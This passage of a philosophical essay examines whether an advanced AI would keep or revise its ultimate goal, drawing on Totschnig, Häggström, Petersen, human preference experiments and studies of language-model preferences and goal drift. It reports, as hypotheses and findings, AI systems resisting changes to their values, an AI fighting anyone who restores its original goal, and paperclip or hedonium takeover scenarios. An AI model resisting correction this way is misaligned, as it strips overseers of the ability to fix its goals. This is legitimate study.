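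It could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function, but then the thumbtack maker would have had less reason to trust it. Miller and colleagues add that if many AIs competed so fiercely that the slightest disadvantage was fatal, each might have to give up nearly all of its original goal, and the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function. They conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that nearly every combination could exist in some environment.

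All these exceptions follow from the finality argument's premise that an agent judges a change by its present goal. None of them involves an AI that comes to see that paper clips don't matter very much. People could benefit from these exceptions only if they could offer the AI something or threaten it.

### Totschnig's argument from validity

Totschnig thinks an AI could change its goal for a different reason. He starts with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when someone gives up a political cause after many years and devotes herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a well-defined ultimate goal, because evolution and society gave her a jumble of conflicting motives. They add that a programmer can give a machine a clear goal. Totschnig thinks this answer explains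 some changes of goal, but not all.

Totschnig's other inconclusive objection is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Someone who wanted to turn everything in existence into office supplies would strike us as mad. Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer that this is a human reaction, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to share it. Totschnig accepts this warning in principle, but points out that human intelligence is the only kind of general intelligence anyone knows well, so it is hard to tell which of its features belong to intelligence as such and which are peculiar to humans. This uncertainty doesn't support his objection either, since the habit of questioning one's goals could easily be peculiar to humans.

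The objection he considers decisive is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. Part of his case is the argument from meaning, that a goal's terms change their meaning as the agent learns. Someone could reply that the agent is still trying to follow the goal it started with, just as a judge who interprets a constitution isn't writing her own. So Totschnig adds a further argument, which he calls incontrovertible:

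1. A general AI would understand the world broadly, including its own history and the nature of goals.
2. It would therefore know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it.
3. It would regard a goal without such support as irrelevant.
4. So it would adopt only a goal that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

The values an AI recognised would depend on where values come from, which philosophers disagree about. Totschnig distinguishes four possible sources: the objective world, the agent's reason, its evolution, and its will. He argues that whichever is the real source, we should expect the AI to change its original goal when it finds values there. This is hardest to believe if the source is the will, because it isn't clear why an AI that wills to make paper clips should look for other values.

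### From understanding a standard to accepting it

The argument's weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A historian may fully understand what made a monk's vow valid in the twelfth century without feeling bound by any vow. Similarly, an AI might know that people think goals need a justification, predict accurately which justifications they would accept, and still make clips. To give up its goal for lack of a justification, it would also have to care about having a justified goal.

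Totschnig could reply that an unsupported goal really is irrelevant, and that the AI would know this, not just that people think so. But Hume and Frankfurt would deny that such a goal is irrelevant, and if they are right, the AI makes no mistake in pursuing it. On Totschnig's own view, the chain of support also has to end somewhere. If a goal needs a value to support it, we can ask what supports the value, and if some values need no support, he has to explain why making clips couldn't be one of them.

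Totschnig's argument works better for an agent that learned to have goals the way Brandom thinks children do. A child comes to care about reasons while learning to answer objections, rather than first acquiring a theory of reasons and then deciding whether to care about it. An AI that developed in the same way might well be unable to dismiss a good objection to its goal. But this would be a consequence of its upbringing, and Totschnig wants a conclusion that holds for any general intelligence, however it developed.

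The physicist David Deutsch drew a similarly general conclusion in his 2019 essay "Beyond Reward and Punishment". He contrasts an ordinary chess program, which can only look for winning moves, with an artificial general intelligence, which might play because it enjoyed the game, or might refuse to play. He argues that a mind that could create any kind of new idea would have to be capable of disobedience. He is probably right that such a mind could think about disobeying. But it could do so without being tempted to disobey, just as a grandmaster can understand every argument for giving up chess without being tempted to quit.

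### Whether judging a goal requires another goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in 2021. As Häggström reports it, they think the usual case for danger from AI relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". In the broader sense, a superintelligent AI would be better than people in virtually every area of thought, including ethics, so it should realise that it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paper clips. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for intelligence in the narrower sense of skill at achieving goals one already has.

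Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its ultimate goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so. But he expects it to change the goal only rarely, mostly in special situations like the one with the mountain of clips. If it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making clips, it will judge "better" by the number of clips, because making clips is still its goal.

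The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond making clips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, making clips had never been its ultimate goal. Its real goal, he said, must have been something like "make clips until you find a worthier goal by such-and-such a measure, then pursue that".

This is one side of Hume's dilemma, and it makes the finality argument much less useful as a prediction. If we redescribe an AI's goal whenever its behaviour changes, no behaviour could count as a change of ultimate goal. A factory owner who told a machine to make clips wants to know whether it will keep making them. It doesn't help him to hear that if the machine stops, it must have had a more complicated goal all along. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have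 a stable goal of this kind.

Müller and Cannon also complain that their opponents arbitrarily limit what an AI can think. In their account of the opposing view, an AI that wants to win at the board game Go can think of robbing a bank to bribe the other player, but can't think that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström replies that the AI can consider the second thought but will reject it as false, since to this AI "negative utility" means fewer wins. If we instead defined the phrase as, for example, breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the AI would agree that killing everyone has negative utility but wouldn't care.

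Häggström thinks this reply would fail if three conditions all held: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is, and any such agent that finds out will be moved to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström doubts that they hold, but he doesn't claim to have refuted them. Totschnig's argument needs something like the last condition, though for values in general rather than for morality.

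Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, compares a developing AI's goal to a moving point in a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If all three conditions about morality hold, it can rest only at the true morality. The truth may lie between these extremes, with perhaps a few dozen resting places, some good for people and some terrible. In that case, builders couldn't give an AI any goal they liked. They would have to start its goal close enough to a good resting place for it to end up there.

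### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

Petersen tries to show that an AI would become ethical because it cares about keeping its goals coherent. He begins with an AI whose goal is too complex to program in advance, so it has to work out the details by fitting its beliefs and aims together. He argues that such an agent's goals must also cohere over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman called Hortense, who has the same attitude to Tuesdays as Parfit's man. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She hardly seems to be a single agent, because she and her future self are working against each other.

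An AI can't coherently treat its future self as an enemy either, but software can split into copies and design successors. Petersen argues that for such an agent there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goal. Both belong to the same "thread" of purposes. He argues that the thread also includes the AI's designers, because they gave it its goal, so it should interpret that goal in light of what they wanted. The designers of a paperclip-making AI wanted clips that could hold paper, so a world with no paper and no people would not be what they wanted.

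One objection is that a designer might want to destroy humanity. Petersen replies that the designer also got her goals partly from other people, and that the AI will find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. The AI ends up trying to fit everybody's goals into one coherent set. He thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is much less convincing than the forward one, because an agent that wants clips has an obvious reason to care whether its successors will make them, but its goal gives it no similar reason to care what its predecessors intended. A woman may inherit a shop that her grandfather opened to ruin a rival, and run it well without caring about the rivalry. Petersen's argument is stronger when the AI is still unsure what its goal is, because the designers' intentions are then good evidence about it.

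Gibbard's coherent Caligula is a problem for the final step. He could carefully consider everyone's goals only to learn how to make people suffer. For Petersen's conclusion to follow, the AI must treat the fact that someone wants something as a reason to provide it. A coherent agent must avoid conflicts among the considerations it accepts, but it doesn't obviously have to accept this one as a reason.

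Petersen calls this the best story he can construct, and puts the chance that superintelligent AIs would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that the story wouldn't apply to an AI whose goal was so simple that the AI didn't need to learn it.

### Changing a goal by mistake

The finality argument is about changes that an agent makes knowingly. Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that an AI could also change its utility function by accident. It chooses actions by predicting their results, but its predictions can't be perfect, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. It may therefore change its utility function through an action that it expected to leave the function alone. For example, an AI that moves to a faster computer to make more clips might accidentally damage its goal during the move.

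Even if an AI took great care to preserve its goal, small risks of changing it by accident would add up if it modified itself often. If each of 100 upgrades had a 1% chance of altering the goal, the original would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving them all. After an accidental change, the finality argument would apply to the new goal, so the AI would have no reason to restore the old one and might resist anyone who tried.

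Dennis also thinks that some AIs would change their utility functions deliberately. Step 2 of the finality argument may not describe a system that avoids risks or settles for a good-enough action, but this doesn't show that such a system would change its goal. A cautious agent may have even more reason to keep its goal if the effects of changing it are hard to predict.

Dennis also criticizes Totschnig's idea that an AI with a fixed ultimate goal lacks full autonomy. An AI whose fixed goal is to serve humanity might start by making paper clips, decide that the world has enough of them, and turn to something more useful. Dennis says many people would call this AI fully autonomous, and she sees no obvious reason why it couldn't be, though Totschnig would presumably say that it has only found new means to the same end. She suggests that an AI might be both autonomous and friendly if people could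 give it fixed, accurately specified values. Someone could therefore accept the finality argument without concluding that an AI must be rigid or lack autonomy.

### Whether training produces fixed goals

An agent with a fixed goal may protect it, but critics on an online forum have argued that this doesn't explain where such an agent would come from. Learning tends to reinforce whatever worked in particular situations, so it might produce many different tendencies and no overall goal. An AI assistant might learn to be playful when it helps with a birthday poem and cautious when it discusses medicines, without one aim that explains both. Human beings, the only general intelligences we know, seem more like this than like an agent whose only goal is to make paper clips.

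Such an agent might also have a reason to acquire new values. Someone with ordinary decent values, such as kindness and not stealing, may be unable to decide from these alone which charity to support. She might read some moral philosophy and adopt a principle that gives an answer and conflicts with her older values as little as possible. If the principle permitted stealing, she could restrict it or reject it. An AI with several values could add a new one in the same way, and its old values would then help determine which one it adopted, instead of only giving it reasons to avoid new values.

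Defenders of the finality argument expect unstable goals to become stable eventually. In one thought experiment, Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to protect the sheep and werewolf Alice wants to eat them, so each would like to lock the other up. They agree that a permanent goal would be better than endless struggle, and disagree only about whose goal it should be. If they could rewrite their shared mind, they might settle on a compromise and make it permanent. An AI with conflicting goals might do the same.

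This argument is reasonable for agents that can rewrite themselves and whose conflicting goals do them great harm, but Alice's case is extreme. An agent can be playful about poems and cautious about medicines without any struggle, and Thornley's agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation without filling those gaps, at least when it can foresee its choices. The pressure towards a single fixed goal may therefore be strong in some systems and very weak in others.

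The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they absorb human values as well as knowledge from the human writing they learn from. In his view, they need these values to recognise what is relevant. Without values, any intelligent system would have too many possibilities to search, and no computer could calculate a realistic utility function over them all. He adds that language models get their goals from their users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate.

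Heylighen gives a good reason to doubt that training on human text would produce a pure paper-clip maker. But a model that learns human values from that text also learns the bad ones, since human writing contains cruelty. It may also be able to represent a value without acting on it, as a novelist can understand a murderer's desires well enough to write him convincingly without acting on them. Heylighen's point about computation is also less damaging than it seems, because a system can serve a goal well without calculating what is best, as Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting programs do.

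If Heylighen is right that prompts supply the goals, then helping one person write a will was never a model's ultimate goal, and the model doesn't abandon one when it helps the next person plan a holiday. Researchers have to measure how a model behaves to find out whether it has a more lasting goal behind these tasks, and whether that goal is stable.

### Abandoning a goal for a worse one

Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paper-clip AI or anything similar, because a general AI wouldn't keep an absurd goal. But he also concludes that we can't hope to control such an AI by giving it a goal we like.

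The good news doesn't follow even if the rest of his argument is correct. An AI that found no justification for making clips might replace that goal with another just as dangerous to people. For example, it might decide that only knowledge had value and turn the Earth into laboratories. Armstrong makes a related point about the claim that superintelligent AIs won't have the goals their makers intend. If the makers fail, the AIs might just as well end up with a wider range of goals than intended, so the claim doesn't show that all such AIs would converge on a few goals, such as moral ones, as people sometimes argue.

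It might not be safe for an AI to discover the true morality either. Häggström mentions a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, an AI that followed it would have a strong reason to rearrange all available matter into whatever felt the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so it would have reason to replace us too. Bostrom suggests that if people could still choose the AI's values, they could compromise by having it convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us.

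Totschnig's argument also applies to good goals. Suppose builders gave an AI the goal of protecting people and described it well. If the finality argument were correct, they could expect the AI to keep protecting people as it became more intelligent. If Totschnig were correct, the AI would at some point ask what made this goal valid, and it might not find an answer.

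## Evidence on how stable the goals of people and AI systems are

Totschnig and his opponents disagree about what an AI would do. Behaviour is evidence on this question, but the same behaviour can have many explanations. Suppose a woman gives £50 to a children's hospital every Christmas for twenty years. She may want the children to get well, or want her neighbours to think her generous, or have forgotten to cancel a standing order. We could learn more by changing her circumstances. If she keeps giving after the hospital stops publishing donors' names, she probably wasn't seeking admiration, and if the hospital closes and she finds another to give to, she hadn't just forgotten to cancel the payments.

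A stable pattern of choice is therefore not enough to make something an ultimate goal. A change in choices also doesn't show that a goal has changed, since the doctor who switched from treatment B to treatment A when the odds fell wanted to save lives throughout.

Choices can look orderly even when there are no preferences behind them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, mention a point the economist Gary Becker made in 1962. Suppose shoppers with $12 each decide at random how much to spend on apples. They spend $6 on average, which buys six apples at $1 each but only three at $2. Demand falls as the price rises, just as it would if the shoppers were weighing apples against everything else they could buy.

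### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. For example, people offered either a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average, often choose the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often name a higher price for the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

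Suppose a man prices the safe bet at $8 and the risky one at $15. If he would also buy at those prices, a trader could sell him the risky bet for $15, let him swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $8. He would be $7 poorer and have no bet left.

Either his preferences are circular or one of his prices is wrong. We can find out which by offering him a choice between the risky bet and $10 for certain. If he takes the bet, his preferences are circular, because he prefers the risky bet to $10, $10 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the risky one. If he takes the $10, his choices are consistent, and only his price of $15 conflicts with them.

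In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that preference reversals happen mainly because people's preferences depend on how they are asked, and that violations of transitivity can't adequately explain them. In particular, people overpriced bets with a small chance of a large payoff. Tversky and his colleagues favour the explanation that people give payoffs more weight when they have to answer with a sum of money than when they choose between bets.

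This evidence does little to undermine transitivity, but it does undermine the method for finding someone's utility function. Asking the doctor what chance of saving 30 patients would be as good as saving 10 for certain is more like asking her to price a bet than to choose between bets. If she would rank the treatments differently when choosing between them, we would need a reason to trust one set of answers over the other.

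Preference reversals are weaker evidence about ultimate goals. The man presumably wants more money rather than less, both when he chooses and when he names a price, but he values one particular means of getting it differently in the two cases.

### Prices that start from a random number

Ariely and his co-authors tested whether people have settled values for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase.

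Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They could rank products of the same kind but had no settled view of how much money each was worth.

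Ariely and colleagues suggest that each person starts with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If her number ends in 25 and she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, then to stay consistent she has to value both wines at $25 or more, and the rare one above the ordinary one. A friend with the same ranges might have refused and settled on a much lower price for the ordinary wine. Both students' later choices would be consistent, so each would seem to have known all along what the wines were worth to her.

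The next experiment used something people could try first, because the students might just have been unsure what the products were like. The researchers played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and 44 cents in a third group that saw no starting price. Ariely and colleagues report that the effect of the starting price did not fade with experience.

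Later researchers disagreed about the size of the effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of the work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and urged caution about striking first results. According to a blog summary, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), they found that the starting price had some influence, roughly half as strong as in the original study. Uri, Joe and Leif replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that Maniadis and his co-authors had wrongly interpreted them as a failure to replicate.

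A person with a complete utility function has no reason to let an irrelevant number change her price at all, so the philosophical point would hold even if the effect on the noise prices were half as large, a gap of about 10 cents on a price of about 40. The finding supports March's view that people's preferences are often unsettled when they choose. It is also a human example of the process Steiner described, in which an agent closes its preferential gaps by staying consistent with its past choices.

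### Values over ten years

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied things closer to ultimate goals than a keyboard, which matters very little to most people. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a popular television show.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten basic values, such as success, security and pleasure, were to them. Half then gave the ratings they thought they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, because both groups were describing the same decade of life. For example, they compared 30-year-olds looking ahead with 40-year-olds looking back.

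At every age, people expected their values to change less than people a decade older remembered theirs changing. The regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.46, where a negative number means that people predicted less change than others remembered. Older people reported and predicted less change than younger ones. The mismatch was also smaller for them, but it remained among people over 50 (−0.34). The researchers found the same pattern for personality among 7,519 people (−0.14), and for favourite music, food, hobbies, holidays and best friends among 7,130 people (−0.19).

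One worry is that people misremember how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did make one such comparison, using a separate survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. People's present personality had a correlation of 0.51 with the one they remembered and 0.65 with the one they predicted. So people seem to have remembered about how much they had changed but underestimated how much they would change in the future.

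This is a reasonable answer for personality, but the evidence on values still depends on people's memories. A person can also rate a value differently without having a new ultimate goal. A man who rates security higher after his daughter is born may now want safety for its own sake, or only because she needs it.

The results weaken one inference from human life to AI, namely that the finality argument is wrong because people often change their values without trying to prevent it. The argument concerns changes an agent foresees. Someone who expects to keep her present values for the rest of her life has no reason to take precautions, however much she would want to protect them.

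### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions without tiring it, and can start each conversation afresh. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models of various sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers showed each model two events at a time and made it choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

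Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* has an average of 1 and *y* an average of 0, both with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. If no choice of averages and variances fits the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking.

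As the models got larger, the fit improved and their preferences became less circular. If a model chose at random between each pair in a set of three options, its choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed cycles.

Mazeika and his co-authors also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. More capable models came closer to meeting this requirement. Then they asked the models open questions, for example which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

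The students in the wine experiment could be consistent by remembering their earlier prices and sticking to them. A model that answers each question in a separate conversation has no earlier answers to remember, so whatever makes its choices consistent must already be in the trained model. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict utilities from the models' internal activity, and these worked better on larger models. The ranking therefore seems to be more than a product of how the researchers combined the answers.

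Showing that the models have a complete utility function would take further evidence. The researchers treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no option for "no preference". An even split could therefore mean indifference or a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, would help distinguish the two, because an indifferent model should then favor that option, while a model with a gap may still split its answers.

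The method of asking also seems to matter for models, as it does for people. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. One could say that the calculation reveals GPT-4o's real values and the denial conceals them. One could equally say that GPT-4o tends to answer the two kinds of question differently, and that neither tendency is more truly its goal than the other.

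The result closest to the finality argument is that larger models tended to give lower ranks to futures that reversed their stronger preferences. When a model preferred one outcome to another, Mazeika and colleagues described a future in which it would prefer the second, and worked out how the model ranked that future. They say the result doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. In other experiments, however, language models have sometimes, without being instructed to, tried to prevent changes to their values.

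### Keeping to a goal during a long task

A model might rank outcomes consistently in short conversations but lose track of its goal in a long one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 for goal drift: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They judged only the models' behavior and made no claims about internal states.

Each model managed an imaginary investment fund. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and it then bought and sold shares quarter by quarter. The main score is the proportion of the available budget that the model invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the proportion it invested that way under pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure but only 60% under pressure, its score would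 be 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the maximum is 1.

In the first experiment, the pressure came from news stories and emails in which investors and employees complained about the fund's direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change the model's goal. When the goal was to maximise profits and the pressure was to lower emissions, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters. With the goals reversed, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger instruction that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

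Some of this may not have been drift. A human manager whose instructions simply mention profits might reasonably conclude, after dozens of emails from investors who care about emissions, that the fund's owners want something else. Dewey would probably call that learning. The researchers also noticed that messages worked better when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. So a model might give up the goal in its instructions because it is keeping to an older one from its training.

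The second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model had to pursue profits first as a means to reducing emissions later, then return to its original goal and sell the polluting shares. The researchers always used the strong instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, including runs with hostile messages. It drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old shares, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. The models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones, although their instructions told them to sell.

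Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. A long stretch of filler text between the instructions and the decisions produced much less drift, so the length of the record alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, models became more likely to go wrong as the number of such sentences grew. This suggests that the models were copying their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If so, GPT-4o mini kept pursuing profits out of habit, not because it had come to value them.

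Copying may also partly explain the differences between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun. Sonnet sometimes bought the wrong shares when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done when continuing its own record. But large differences between the two models remained, and most of the changes were not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet. The test also covers only goals given in a model's instructions, not any the model may have acquired in training. A follow-up to their experiment, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

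### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A machine that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a machine with no stable goal should go wrong in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to sort the errors of AI models. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees. If the room is always at 23, the average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If the room is at 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance, because the average temperature is 20. If the room is at 21 half the time and 25 the other half, the bias is 3 and the variance is 4, so the error is 3² + 4 = 13. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 4/13, or about 31%, in this last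 case.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the answers or errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

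Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A rise in incoherence can be misleading because it measures the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a small model has an error of 40, of which 20 is variance, and a large model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance, the large model is more incoherent (80% against 50%) even though its answers vary less.

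Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare these failures to industrial accidents. The conclusion is plausible for the failures they measured, but inconsistent results don't show that an agent's goal is inconsistent. A chess player who wants to win may lose one game by neglecting his king and the next by running out of time. His goal is the same in both games, but it doesn't fully tell him how to play, and harder positions give him more ways to go wrong.

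One of their experiments supports this reading. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as the models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over many steps. Repeated attempts can partly compensate for variance, although an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

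These results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, because the two teams measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's one-letter answers fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts at a task go wrong in the same way. But the contrast limits how far we can generalise from one-letter answers. In one of Hägele and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in almost every attempt at an open question about being disconnected. If the model has a settled preference about being disconnected, that preference didn't determine what it wrote.

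### What each position would predict

People who think an agent's goals are fixed and people who think they can be revised should both expect a capable agent to have few circular preferences at any one time. A fixed goal would make its choices consistent, and so would revising its goals until they fit together. The low rate of circular preferences in large models therefore favours neither side. Inconsistent errors don't favour either side, because both accept that limited agents make mistakes, and more of them on harder tasks.

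The two views make different predictions about first choices in unfamiliar areas. If people had complete goals, the students would have had a price for the noise before anyone mentioned 10 or 50 cents. If people work out their ends as they go, the price should be open at first and more settled later, which is roughly what happened. But defenders of specification also think that people settle such things for reasons, like the student who chose epidemiology after working on the wards, and a social security number is no reason to pay more for wine. The experiment is better evidence that some preferences are undefined than that people define them rationally. A believer in fixed goals could accept that preferences about wine and noises are undefined, and still hold that people have settled views about what matters most to them.

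That reply is harder to defend for changes in basic values, which people who believe ends can be revised would expect over a lifetime. Defenders of fixed goals usually answer that people never had well-defined ultimate goals. They thereby protect the finality argument but concede the critics' claim about people, the only limited agents whose goals anyone has studied over decades.

Goal drift in language models doesn't fit either position very well. An agent with a fixed goal shouldn't lose it by copying its own past behaviour, and an agent that revises its goals should do so for better reasons than habit. A defender of fixed goals can say that the goal in a model's instructions was never its ultimate one. But unless they specify the ultimate goal before the experiment, this defence makes no testable prediction, because it could explain any result.

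Larger models' low ranking of futures in which their preferences are reversed is consistent with both the finality argument and the view that ends are revisable. The descriptions gave no reason for the reversal, and someone who happily revises her ends would also dislike waking up with the opposite preferences for no reason. A fairer test would compare a future in which the model acquires a new preference after learning something that supports it with a future in which the model acquires the same preference through an error in a software update. If the old preference was an ultimate goal, the finality argument implies that the model will rank both futures low, because both serve that goal equally badly. A believer in revisable ends would expect the model to rank the first much higher.

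## Whether being designed with goals makes a mind unfree

A good argument and a faulty software update could leave a model with exactly the same new preference. Some philosophers think an agent's freedom depends on which of these happened, and others think it depends only on what the agent is like now. The answer matters for AI because developers choose an AI's first goals, much as the maker of Sartre's paper-knife decides what it is for. But nobody chooses the genes and upbringing from which her own goals grew. If people can be free anyway, we need to know what difference a designer makes. (Most philosophers in this debate mean by freedom the control someone needs in order to deserve praise or blame.)

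### Ann and Beth

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes the case in full. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants her to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and erase her competing ones. Beth now loves her long days in the office, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it.

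Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, so the difference must lie in their pasts. He uses such cases against Frankfurt, who held that if someone is wholehearted about a desire, it makes no difference how she got it. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) claims only that history sometimes matters, not that outside influences always take away freedom. Ann's teachers presumably influenced her too, yet he considers her autonomous.

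*Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) sets out what Mele thinks goes wrong in cases like Beth's. The brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her own values. They also left her practically unable to shed the new ones, meaning nothing she could bring herself to do would free her of them. If a friend had talked Beth into working longer hours, she could have weighed the friend's reasons against everything else she cared about. The brainwashers gave her no reasons to weigh, and they removed the values she might have used to object.

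A good history isn't enough for autonomy either. In another of Mele's cases, an addiction specialist called Alice deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to learn what addiction is like. Later she decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the craving. She acquired it autonomously, but Mele says she is no longer autonomous in having it.

The case of Beth is hard to apply to a newly built AI, because Beth had earlier values to lose and a new AI has none. The condition that Mele now defends covers people who, like Beth, were responsible for their long-standing values until manipulators suddenly reversed them without their consent. His example is an exceptionally kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. By this standard, retraining an AI that had already formed its own considered values would threaten its freedom more clearly than its initial training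 would.

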